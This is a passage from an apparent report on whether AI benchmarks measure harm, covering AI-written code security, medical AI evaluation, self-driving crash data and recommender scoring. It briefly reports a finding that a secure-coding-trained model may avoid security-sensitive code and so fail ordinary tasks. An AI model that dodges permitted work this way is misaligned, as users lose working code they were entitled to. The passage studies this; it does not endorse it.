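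*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows that small differences in code can determine whether an analyser detects a flaw. One CodeQL rule, which looks for unsafe ways of checking a web address, caught two insecure programs but missed two others that had the same flaw in slightly different code. It also flagged a secure program. Peng and colleagues reran CyberSecEval's analyser on that benchmark's own 1,916 vulnerable samples, and it flagged only 562. This was mostly because the samples were incomplete fragments that the analyser could not reliably parse, so this result and the 79 per cent measure different things.

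Even a perfect vulnerability detector would rate useless code as secure, since a program that does nothing has no security holes. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, cites a re-evaluation in which static analysers overestimated security by 7 to 21 times. Between 37 and 60 per cent of the programs they passed as secure did not work.

Separate benchmarks for function and security can miss failures that appear when a task requires both. On separate tests, SafeCoder, a method of training models to write safer code, had greatly improved security with no loss of function. Peng and colleagues tried it on tasks that require both at once. The share of programs that worked fell from 30.77 to 15.35 per cent, and the share that worked and were secure fell from 13.76 to 7.37 per cent. Among working programs, the secure share rose only slightly,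 from 45 to 48 per cent. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive code. A functional benchmark made of algorithm puzzles would not reveal this, because such puzzles rarely require that kind of code.

HumanEval would need different tasks as well as a different metric to become a security benchmark. Few of its problems can be solved with code that works but is unsafe, so a security score would have little to measure.

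### Scoring function and security on the same program

Peng and colleagues' CWEval benchmark has 119 tasks in five programming languages. They cover 31 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of mistakes that lead to security holes. Each task is to write a single function that does something risky, such as opening a file or handling untrusted input. The instructions never mention security, because many users don't think to.

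The benchmark runs each program through two sets of tests. The functional tests resemble HumanEval's, and the security tests are designed to trigger harmful behavior. For instance, if a crafted input could freeze the program, the test supplies such an input and sets a time limit. Peng and colleagues also wrote at least two solutions for every task, including one that passes all the tests and one that passes the functional tests but fails a security test. The pair proves that the task has a secure solution and that an insecure one can pass the functional tests.

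CWEval reports two scores, func@k and func-sec@k. Both use the pass@k formula, but func-sec@k counts a program as correct only if it works and is secure. Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a task, and 6 work, but only 3 of those are secure. For one attempt, func@1 is 1 − 4/10 = 0.60 and func-sec@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For five attempts, func@5 is 1.00, because only four programs fail and any set of five must include one that works. Seven programs are broken or insecure, and 21 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only those programs, so func-sec@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

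| Attempts (k) | Works | Works and is secure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The gap for the same ten programs can therefore be 30 points or 8, depending on how many attempts the evaluator allows. A developer who wanted to look safe could report the score for five attempts without changing the model.

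A score for several attempts also assumes that someone can pick out the good program. Programmers can often find a working program by running functional tests, but finding a secure one takes security tests, which most programmers don't have. In this example, someone who runs only functional tests and picks a working program at random gets an insecure one half the time, however many attempts the model makes. The one-attempt score is closer to that user's experience.

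Real models do not all follow the pattern in the table. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, GPT-4o's gap shrank from 31 points with one attempt to 23 with fifty, but Gemini 1.5 Flash's grew from 35 to 37. Extra attempts help only on tasks where the model sometimes writes a secure program. If it makes the same security mistake every time, func-sec@k stays at zero for any k, while func@k can still rise.

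CWEval tests single functions, which are simpler than real software. *BaxBench* (2025) asks models to write the whole back end of a web application, the part that runs on a server and handles users' data. It combines 28 scenarios, each describing an application, with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. After running functional tests, it attacks each program over the network as an intruder would. For each of the 11 models tested, the attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that passed the functional tests.

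SusVibes gives AI agents tasks from real code repositories, much as SWE-bench does, and tests their changes for both function and security. According to Kadam, 57 per cent of one agent's solutions worked but only 11.8 per cent were secure, so at most about a fifth of its working solutions were secure. Most working solutions remained insecure even when the request included hints about the vulnerability.

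By comparison, 62 per cent of GPT-4o's working programs on CWEval were secure. These benchmarks cover different models and weaknesses, so we can't use them to tell how security changes with task size, but they give no reason to think that CWEval's short functions exaggerate the problem. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that newer models do better on CWEval, though a gap between working and secure programs remains in every model family they tested.

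Security benchmarks for code exist, and they have improved. Kadam lists several others that test whole repositories, including one built from 150 real vulnerabilities, on which the best of six leading agents wrote working and secure code for 25.1 per cent of tasks. Companies cannot be leaving such a test out of launch announcements because it is saturated, but they may be leaving it out because the scores are low, since a company has more to gain from announcing 97 per cent than 25 per cent.

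### What researchers measure

Kadam's review covers 628 studies published between July 2021 and October 2026 on ways to improve AI-written code. Speed was the most common aim (335 studies), followed by security (182) and readability or ease of maintenance (130), and some studies had more than one aim. Most studies (526, or 84 per cent) checked whether the code still worked, but only 70 (11 per cent) measured any quality besides correctness and the one they were trying to improve.

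A study of faster code usually checks that the code gives the right answers but not whether the faster version is easier to attack. A technique could introduce security holes without anyone noticing, and its published results would show only the benefits.

The 11 per cent figure probably overstates how often research on AI-written code measures security, because Kadam excluded studies that measured only correctness. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the papers and extracted most of the data, and Kadam checked its decisions. A second person who recoded a sample agreed with the AI on 86 per cent of the extracted details. Errors at that rate could shift the counts somewhat, but they are unlikely to account for a gap as wide as 84 to 11.

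Security researchers can also overlook correctness. Kadam counted 561 cases in which a technique improved the quality it targeted, and in 161 of them (29 per cent) the study did not report the effect on correctness. These cases cover all three aims, so the figure for security alone may differ. But the SafeCoder result shows why the omission matters for security in particular, because a model can avoid writing dangerous code by not doing the task.

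Some benchmark developers know about the problem and still leave security out of the score. In *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 185 Python tasks, 15 of them on cryptography and logins. The main score is the share of tasks on which a program passes all its hidden functional tests. They also run two static analysers, but list the findings separately and warn that these do not measure a program's security. They do not combine the measures into one number because they could not justify any particular weighting.

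That caution is reasonable, given how often static analysers are wrong, but it means that security doesn't affect a ranking by the main score. The researchers' own audit suggests that this matters even for code written by experts. In five of 138 draft tasks, the auditor found a reproducible security flaw in the reference solution, which the researchers had written.

### What developers report

*SLR-Eval* reviewed product launches to check whether any coding benchmark tests software design. It covered the announcements, model cards and system cards of six companies (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) from October 2025 to October 2026. It found 39 releases that reported results on at least one public coding benchmark, with 26 different benchmarks among them.

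| Benchmark | Releases (of 39) | Companies (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 34 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20 | 6 |
| DeepSWE | 18 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 5 |
| FrontierCode | 9 | 3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3 | 1 |
| HumanEval | 1 | 1 |

In 24 of the 26 benchmarks, each task specifies in advance what the software should do, and the grader checks whether the model's work does it. Terminal-Bench, for example, gives an agent a task to complete on the command line, then tests the resulting state of the machine. The other two benchmarks include questions about existing code, and one of them also covers code review.

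The survey excluded safety evaluations, so it would not have counted a CWEval result published in the safety section of a system card. This list therefore cannot show that developers never report secure-coding scores. Checking that would require reviewing the same 39 releases again with those sections included.

One benchmark on the list, FrontierCode, grades code quality as well as whether the code works. It uses a written checklist to judge whether a change is good enough for a project to accept, and it publishes a combined score alongside the share of correct solutions. FrontierCode appeared in nine releases, so companies have been willing to report a stricter number than the pass rate, at least when the extra requirement is quality that customers want.

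Kadam counted how many of the 628 studies reported each benchmark. The original HumanEval appeared in 85, while CWEval and CyberSecEval appeared in 15 each. But HumanEval is more than two years older than CyberSecEval, so it has had more time to spread. LiveCodeBench, a functional benchmark of contest problems, is a fairer comparison because it came out in 2024, a few months after CyberSecEval. It appeared in 14 studies, one fewer than CyberSecEval.

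That result is surprisingly even, but Kadam's sample favours the security benchmark, CyberSecEval, because 182 of the studies aimed to improve security and none measured only correctness. Even so, only 15 studies used CyberSecEval, about a twelfth of the number that aimed to improve security. The number that used HumanEval was about a sixth of the number that measured correctness. HumanEval's lead is partly due to its age, and may also be partly due to security researchers having several competing benchmarks and no agreed default.

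## What do medical AI benchmarks count, and what do they leave out?

Most medical AI benchmarks score exam answers or diagnoses rather than harm, even though doctors have recorded the harm that treatments do for much longer than programmers have counted security holes. The main benchmarks for dangerous advice are less than two years old.

### The licensing exam as a benchmark

The usual test of a model's medical knowledge is MedQA, released in 2021. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) reports that it has 12,723 questions in the format of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) reprint a typical question from that exam in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*. A 46-year-old woman has double vision, hot flushes, a fast pulse, an enlarged thyroid gland and weight loss. The candidate has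 to pick the cause of her eye trouble from a list, and the right answer is a build-up of certain sugar molecules in the eye socket.

Medical exam questions suit machine testing because each has one right answer that a program can check, and people understand what passing the exam means for a doctor. Patient records are much harder to get because privacy rules limit what AI companies can see. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute the popularity of exam questions to convenience and argue that benchmark developers put academic needs ahead of clinical ones.

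Scores rose quickly. Google's Med-PaLM 2 answered 86.5 per cent of MedQA correctly, and by the end of 2025 Wu and colleagues considered the traditional tests of medical knowledge saturated. But doctors also go through years of supervised training, and nobody takes an exam pass as proof that a student can safely treat patients alone.

Multiple-choice questions also hide omissions, which made up most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found, because a candidate who picks one answer from a list cannot leave anything out. The questions supply every relevant fact, whereas patients ask things like "Why is my stomach swollen and hard?" and leave the doctor to find out the rest. A wrong answer loses one mark whether the mistake would be a minor inconvenience or fatal.

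Researchers can add a harm score to an existing benchmark. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa had a small language model, Ministral-14B, answer 3,000 questions from MedQA and two similar benchmarks. Five language models then rated each answer from 0 to 1 for seven kinds of harm, including false information, loss of privacy and needless expense. An answer counted as "critical" if its median rating for any kind of harm reached 0.4. On MedQA, 121 of 902 answers (13.4 per cent) were critical, compared with 2.9 per cent on PubMedQA, which asks about research findings.

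This method is cheap to run but a weak measure of danger to patients. One of the five judges was Ministral-14B itself. False information triggered most of the critical ratings, so the harm score partly repeats what an accuracy score already measures.

### How often do studies measure anything besides accuracy?

The best-known count comes from a systematic review of 519 studies, from January 2022 to February 2024, that tested language models on healthcare tasks. Of these, 95.4 per cent used accuracy as a main measure. Only 15.8 per cent looked at fairness, bias or toxicity, and 14.8 per cent at robustness, meaning whether answers hold up when the input changes slightly. About six studies (1.2 per cent) assessed calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

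Medical knowledge was tested in 44.5 per cent of the studies, mostly with exam questions, while a single study tested prescription writing. Only 5 per cent used data from real patients.

The review had no category for harm to patients, although people often quote these figures as evidence that medical AI research neglects safety. Its seven categories were accuracy, calibration, robustness, factuality, comprehensiveness, deployment, and a combined category for fairness, bias, and toxicity. A study that counted dangerous recommendations would have had no obvious place. Some of the work on comprehensiveness probably bore on harm, since an incomplete answer can be dangerous. The reviewers also sorted most studies by title and abstract, so they could have missed measures that appeared only in the body of a paper.

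Draelos and colleagues cite another review that examined attention to safety more directly. It covered studies of language models giving medical advice and found that 68 per cent did not consider patient safety. About a third did, a much higher share than the 15.8 per cent for bias and toxicity would suggest.

Both of those reviews counted studies, while Chen and colleagues scored 56 benchmarks against MedCheck, a checklist of 46 criteria. A language model proposed each score from the benchmark's paper and documentation, and three researchers checked and corrected it.

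| Shortcoming | Benchmarks (of 56) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No test of how the model handles uncertainty | 51 | 91% |
| No test of robustness | 50 | 89% |
| No safeguard against models having seen the answers | 49 | 88% |
| Safety and fairness absent from the design | 25 | 45% |
| Only one quality measured, such as accuracy | 19 | 34% |

By this count, 31 of the 56 benchmarks took at least some account of safety or fairness. That looks better than the result for the studies, but the criterion was easy to meet. The relevant checklist question is whether a benchmark's developers "consider potential risks and biases in model outputs", and they could get partial credit. A benchmark can meet this criterion without producing a number for comparing two models on harm.

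The high figures for uncertainty and robustness also matter for safety, though neither is a harm metric. If a model gives a wrong answer without warning that it is unsure, nothing prompts the doctor to check it. Wu and colleagues point out that people become less likely to catch errors as systems become more reliable.

### Harmful answers to ordinary questions

The simplest way to measure harmful advice is to have doctors read it. In late 2024, Draelos and colleagues asked four public chatbots 222 questions, typing each one as a patient might. The questions covered general medicine, children's health and women's health. The researchers chose questions that asked for advice rather than facts because people are more likely to act on advice.

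Fifteen physicians then judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They marked an answer as problematic if it fell below what a qualified specialist would write, and as unsafe if acting on it could hurt someone. One unsafe answer was a suggestion to drink salty broth during an illness, which could harm a week-old baby. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6 per cent for Claude to 43.2 per cent for Llama. Claude also had the lowest share of unsafe answers, at 5 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for both GPT-4o and Llama.

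These chatbots are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Only one physician judged each question, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed. The physicians also rated no answers written by doctors, so the study cannot show whether 5 per cent is worse than the rate at a busy clinic.

A review like this also has to be repeated for every new model. OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, avoids that by having physicians list in advance what a good answer should contain and what it should avoid. An automatic grader then checks the model's reply to a health conversation against that list, adding points for good content and subtracting points for bad advice.

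Negative points are an improvement on exam scoring, where the worst possible answer gets zero, but a single total can still hide harm. Suppose a list gives 6 points for telling the patient to seek urgent care, 4 points for asking about other medicines, and −4 for recommending a drug that could make the bleeding worse. A reply that does all three scores 6, the same as a reply that only tells the patient to seek urgent care. A reader would need a separate count of the negative items to see that the first reply contains dangerous advice.

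Draelos and colleagues also object that HealthBench penalises only the mistakes that a physician thought to list for each question, and no list can cover every way to give bad medical advice.

Wu and colleagues dealt with this problem in their NOHARM benchmark by collecting possible mistakes first. They asked eight language models for both good and bad recommendations on each case, merged the duplicates among the 17,278 suggestions, and had specialists rate the resulting list. The list still isn't complete, but it includes many recommendations that models actually make.

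One of the cases shows how this kind of scoring can catch differences in the advice models give. A 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer has had a severe reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab, and her doctor asks whether she can continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead, with a slower infusion and other drugs to dampen the reaction. Both models recognised that the reaction was severe, so both would have answered an exam question about its severity correctly.

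Rating the 100 cases took a great deal of expert work. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action, which produced 12,747 ratings, almost exactly the number of questions in MedQA.

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, which lowers the severe-error rates. The automatic grader raises them, because it often marked an action as missing when the model had implied it without stating it. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the results as potential harm, which would become real only if a doctor followed the advice as though it were complete. They warn against reading the rates as the frequency of injuries in practice.

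They also took a precaution that most of the benchmarks in the MedCheck audit lacked. They published 30 per cent of the cases and kept the rest private, then trained a model on the public cases to see how prior exposure would affect its scores. That model scored nearly perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models being evaluated showed this pattern.

### Does an exam score predict NOHARM results?

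If models that did well on MedQA also gave the safest advice, a separate harm benchmark would add little. Wu and colleagues tested this in the first version of their study, from December 2025, which covered 31 models. They compared NOHARM results with results on MedQA and four general tests of AI ability.

The safety score, which weighted errors by severity, had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Each test therefore accounts for less than half of the variation in safety scores (37 per cent for GPQA Diamond and 41 per cent for LMArena, found by squaring the correlations).

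MedQA had no significant correlation with safety, but it did correlate (0.51) with restraint, the researchers' term for the tendency to avoid recommending care of doubtful value. None of the five tests predicted completeness, the share of cases where a model recommended everything that specialists considered highly appropriate.

This result means that a hospital could not have used MedQA, the field's standard exam, to choose the safest of these models. It doesn't prove that medical knowledge is irrelevant to safety. With only 31 models, a modest correlation can fail to reach significance, and MedQA scores near the ceiling vary little, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

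The same study compared the models with ten physicians on 30 of the cases. The best model scored 9.7 points higher than the physicians on safety, and the physicians scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. The current version adds a randomised study of 101 physicians who each wrote treatment plans for six cases. They had no AI for two cases, a GPT-5.4 assistant for two, and any resource they liked for the other two.

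Physicians' plans improved significantly with AI help, but the physicians often left out appropriate advice the assistant had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the assistant. A benchmark that tests the model alone, whether an exam or a harm benchmark, cannot detect this loss.

Smaller projects are trying to make individual failures easier to inspect. *MedFailBench* (Ozkan, 2026) is a collection of 44 invented cases that labels each failure by type and by severity from 1 to 5. The most common type is a missed emergency, with 16 cases. The project publishes no ranking of models and is more of a catalogue than a benchmark. So far one doctor has reviewed all the cases, which shows how much a single clinician can do without the large panel that NOHARM needed.

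### Refusing harmful requests

Several medical benchmarks with "safety" or "harm" in their names are misuse benchmarks, which test whether models refuse harmful requests rather than what advice they give. Draelos and colleagues describe one of these, MedSafetyBench (2024), as a test of medical ethics and harmful requests, such as asking for help with a fake medical degree.

In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a harder test of this kind called MedHarm. Its 1,100 requests cover ten subjects, including covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and drug interactions, and many sound like something a clinician or student might ask. They used GPT-5 to judge whether each answer contained unsafe content and whether it gave instructions someone could act on.

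GPT-5.3 did best of the 15 models, giving unsafe answers to 0.2 per cent of requests. GPT-5.5, a newer model from the same company, gave unsafe answers to 4.1 per cent. The largest differences were between versions of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that had received different kinds of extra training on medical material.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Unsafe answers | Answers with usable harmful instructions |
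|---|---|---|
| General-purpose (Instruct) | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Aloe-Beta | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |

All three medical versions were less safe than the general-purpose one, but the gap ranged from about 3 to 60 points. Medical training can destroy a model's tendency to refuse, though it evidently doesn't have to. A developer who checked only exam scores couldn't tell which had happened.

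A model that refused everything would give no unsafe answers on MedHarm but would do badly on NOHARM, where omissions count as errors. Li and colleagues try to correct for this by also scoring "safe helpfulness", which rewards a model for directing the user to proper care without giving dangerous details.

Refusal tests are also much easier to build at scale. Language models drafted the first MedHarm requests, people edited them, and another model did the grading. CARES, a related benchmark, has more than 18,000 prompts. Counting medical safety benchmarks, or the items in them, therefore tends to overstate how much anyone has tested for harm in ordinary use. Even the requests that matter most can be scarce in general medical benchmarks. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa cite a finding that questions about suicide and self-harm make up less than 0.7 per cent of these benchmarks.

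### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which language models act as a panel of doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced that the system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while general physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

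The test is much closer to medical practice than an exam is. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the system, describes how the researchers turned 304 published cases into simulated consultations. The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to ask questions and order tests. A second model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the system requests it. If the system orders a test that the doctors in the original case never ran, the second model generates a plausible result, so that a missing result doesn't reveal that the line of inquiry is wrong.

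A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and grades it from 1 to 5. The headline accuracy is the share of cases that get a 4 or 5.

| Grade | What it means | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The same diagnosis, or a more specific one | Right |
| 4 | The right disease with a minor detail missing, so treatment would barely change | Right |
| 3 | The right general category with a major error that would change the tests or outlook | Wrong |
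| 2 | A superficial resemblance that would misdirect the investigation | Wrong |
| 1 | No real overlap, and likely to lead to harmful care | Wrong |

Harm appears in the scoring only in the wording of the lowest grade, and the accuracy figure merges that grade with the two above it. Publishing the share of cases at each grade would be an easy first step, but the grades would still be a poor measure of harm, because they record how far a diagnosis is from the right one, and a near miss can be deadly. For example, mistaking bacterial meningitis for viral meningitis fits grade 3, since the general category is right and the cause is wrong, but a patient who went without antibiotics could die.

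The other measure in the 2025 report was the cost of the tests, which Nori and colleagues used partly as a stand-in for other burdens on the patient, such as how invasive a test is. One version of the system, using OpenAI's o3 model, got 79.9 per cent of cases right at an average cost of $2,397, while o3 alone got 78.6 per cent at $7,850. Price is a rough guide to risk, since an MRI scan costs far more than an ordinary X-ray and exposes the patient to no radiation, though ordering fewer needless tests probably does spare patients some harm. Tests in the simulation only return results, so a biopsy never causes bleeding and patients never get worse while waiting.

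The 2026 study kept this basic approach, using measures that do not count harm. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the simulation assessed accuracy, requests for evidence and estimated test costs, but did not establish what would happen to patients.

An accuracy gap this large still matters for safety. On the hard cases, MAI-DxO was wrong 17 per cent of the time and the physicians 64 per cent. Even if all of the system's errors were dangerous, the physicians would make more dangerous errors if more than about 27 per cent of theirs were dangerous (17 divided by 64). For the emergency cases, the threshold is about 38 per cent. The system would therefore be more dangerous than these physicians only if its errors were several times more likely to be dangerous.

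That calculation covers only wrong diagnoses, and only these physicians. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases, and neither took part in the comparison. A hospital deciding whether to use the system would also need to know what goes wrong in the 17 per cent.

### How drug trials report harm

In a drug trial, investigators have to record adverse events, meaning any medical problem that occurs after a patient starts the treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. An event is serious if it kills the patient, threatens their life, puts them in hospital or keeps them there longer, or leads to lasting disability or a birth defect. Trial reports normally list these events for each group of patients, alongside the results on whether the drug worked. Many reports are incomplete, but readers know what should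 be there and can ask for it.

Unlike the physicians who write a HealthBench list, investigators in a drug trial don't have to predict every harm in advance. If patients on a heart drug start getting liver damage, the investigators record it even though nobody was looking for it. The comparison group then helps show whether the drug was responsible.

Wu and colleagues borrowed the "number needed to harm" from this tradition for the first version of NOHARM. The statistic is roughly how many patients receive a treatment for each one it injures. They calculated it by dividing 1 by the share of cases with a severe error. On the current figures, that gives about 4 cases for the worst model (1/0.246) and 34 for the best (1/0.029).

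In a trial, however, the calculation starts from the difference between two groups:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with treatment − risk without it)

If the "without" group is NOHARM's hypothetical adviser that does nothing, with a risk of 37 per cent, the result for the worst model is 1 / (0.246 − 0.37), or about −8. The minus sign means the model prevents harm, with about one fewer potentially severe error for every eight cases. So the same model can look alarming or helpful, depending on the comparison. Doing nothing is a poor comparison for most patients, who would otherwise see a doctor. The fairest comparison would be the care they would have received without AI.

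Medical AI benchmarks can test for harm, even though they come long before a system reaches patients and simulated patients can't have adverse events. Drug developers similarly test a new compound for toxicity in the laboratory and in animals before giving it to people, and a compound that works well can fail at that stage. NOHARM is closer to a toxicity test than MedQA is, because it tests for harm as well as benefit.

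Microsoft now plans a study in a hospital. Investigators there could record missed emergencies, delays in treatment, and complications from tests the system recommended, and compare them with outcomes for similar patients whose doctors work without the system.

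## Do driving, recommendation and education show the same pattern?

Automated driving already has a record of harm like the one investigators could keep for Microsoft's diagnostic system in a hospital. Companies in the United States must report serious crashes to the government, and one, Waymo, publishes its injury rate beside that of human drivers. Recommender systems, which choose films, products or posts for people, have no comparable record, while research on AI in schools has begun to produce one.

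### Two ways to score a planned path

Much driving research tests planners, programs that take in sensor data and decide where the car will go over the next few seconds. The traditional score is displacement error, the average distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took on the same recorded journey:

displacement error = (1/T) × Σ distance(pₜ, hₜ)

Here pₜ is the planned position at moment t, hₜ is the human's position, and T is the number of moments compared. The formula doesn't account for direction. If the human passed a cyclist with a metre to spare, a plan that passes a metre closer gets the same error as one that passes a metre farther away, although the closer one hits the cyclist.

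*NAVSIM* (Dauner and colleagues, 2024) describes a severe case of this problem in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset. About 75 per cent of its scenes are simple straight driving, and a "blind" model that used only the car's own motion and no camera input could match the best displacement scores.

Researchers did not ignore collisions altogether. *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Latent World Model* (2024) follows several earlier papers in reporting a collision rate beside the displacement error. NAVSIM goes further by building collisions into the score that ranks the planners. It takes a real scene, fixes the planner's path for four seconds, and simulates the result while the other road users move as they did in the recording. The score for a scene is:

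score = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × safe gap + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term runs from 0 to 1. A plan that covers 80 per cent of the reference distance and is otherwise perfect scores 0.92, while one that covers the full distance but includes an at-fault collision with a pedestrian scores 0.

The first NAVSIM contest, in 2024, drew 463 entries from 143 teams despite the benchmark's harsh penalties, and researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *ReactDrive* (2026). The blind model scored only 65.6 out of 100 on it, compared with about 84 for the better planners of the time and 94.8 for the human drivers.

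A planner with a high average score can still cause collisions. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for newer planners. The best scored 93.5, almost level with the humans. Its no-collision score was 98.6, which means it had an at-fault collision in between 1.4 and 2.8 per cent of scenes, because hitting a stationary object loses only half the scene's no-collision score. The human drivers had no at-fault collisions, but the planner made up most of the difference by covering more ground. The humans' perfect record is an artefact of how the scenes were selected, since Dauner and colleagues removed every scene in which the human scored below 0.8, and any at-fault collision would have put the score below that.

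Wang and colleagues also checked whether these scores predict performance in Bench2Drive, a simulator where the planner drives whole routes and other vehicles react to it. Low displacement error is supposed to mean good driving, so it should have a strong negative correlation with the simulator's driving score. Across seven planners, the correlation was −0.36, which is no better than chance. The NAVSIM score had a correlation of 0.90 with the driving score across eight planners.

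However, NAVSIM's progress term alone had a correlation of 0.83, and its collision term only 0.45. The lower figure doesn't mean collisions are unimportant, because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that term, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. The simulator's driving score also rewards finishing the route. One version multiplies the score by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and by 0.7 for each instance of driving too slowly, so two instances of slow driving lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does.

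*S2Planner* (2026) points out that NAVSIM also does not test longer drives among vehicles that react. The benchmark ignores most cases where another car rear-ends the automated one, on the grounds that the automated car is not at fault.

### Crashes on public roads

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required crash reports since 2021. Its order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in certain conditions, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person watches the road. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules for the 106 companies named in the order. A company must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. Crashes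 count if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. For automated driving systems, companies must also report crashes in which a vehicle is towed away, and many that only damage property.

NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year on automated driving and 3,704 on driver assistance, and it publishes them monthly. It does not require companies to report how far their cars have driven. Commenters asked it to add mileage, but NHTSA refused, saying its reporting order exists to catch defects early and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The public therefore sees crash counts without crash rates, so a company with a large fleet will look worse than one with a small fleet.

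Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its reported crashes with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same five areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
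| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag set off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

That is about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers, and about 183 crashes with any injury, compared with 1,024.

The human injury rate is adjusted upward because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74 per cent, down from 82. The serious-injury figure isn't adjusted this way, so it may understate the advantage.

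Other choices in the comparison are harder to test. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so comparing Waymo with a sober, attentive driver would be a stricter test. The data include hardly any driving in snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed to Waymo's restriction to pre-mapped city roads. Fatal crashes are so rare that even this mileage can't establish much about them. Waymo called the data "unequivocal" when it announced the figures in September, but concedes in its notes on method that no perfect comparison exists. Still, the crash reports and mileage are public, so sceptics can repeat the calculations.

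The road data also show a weakness in the benchmark. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of Waymo's injury crashes, nearly half the total, and Waymo's advantage over human drivers is much smaller for these (48 per cent) than for crashes at junctions (96 per cent). Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so some of these are presumably cars running into the back of a Waymo, which is the kind of crash that NAVSIM leaves out.

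### Why crashes get counted

Crashes are hard to miss because they leave damaged cars, injured people and insurance claims. Police were recording them long before self-driving cars existed, so Waymo has a human crash rate to compare with its own.

To report a crash to NHTSA, companies only need to know whether the automation was on in the 30 seconds before it. They don't have to decide whether the automation caused the crash, which would be much harder. Drug trials also record adverse events without first deciding whether the drug caused them.

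The law then requires companies to hand over results they might prefer to keep, though this requirement has proved less secure than it sounds. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* reports that some people expected the Trump administration to repeal the order behind it in 2025, but NHTSA only relaxed the order. NHTSA now plans to make it a permanent regulation.

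The law applies to driver-assistance systems, but the harm they cause is harder to see. Most cars with these systems belong to private owners, and many can't send the manufacturer much data. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch, and that a manufacturer with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone. Consumer Reports (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators called a month later. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system rather than to detect crashes.

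Consumer Reports wanted NHTSA to make companies look for crashes whenever they have the technical means. NHTSA kept its existing rule, which requires a company to report a crash once it hears of it from any source. A manufacturer that monitors its cars less closely can therefore have a cleaner record, much as an AI developer that tests for fewer harms has fewer bad results to publish.

### The Netflix Prize and the error score

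In October 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own system did. A team won the money in 2009. The contest measured accuracy by root-mean-square error:

RMSE = √[(1/n) × Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)²]

Squaring the errors makes one large mistake count for more than several small ones, but a mistake is large only if the predicted rating was several stars off. The metric doesn't measure whether the film upset anyone or whether the customer would have been better off sleeping than watching it.

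RMSE can be a poor guide to which recommendations people will like. Suppose a customer would give four films 5, 4, 3 and 2 stars, and two systems predict those ratings.

| Film | Actual rating | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
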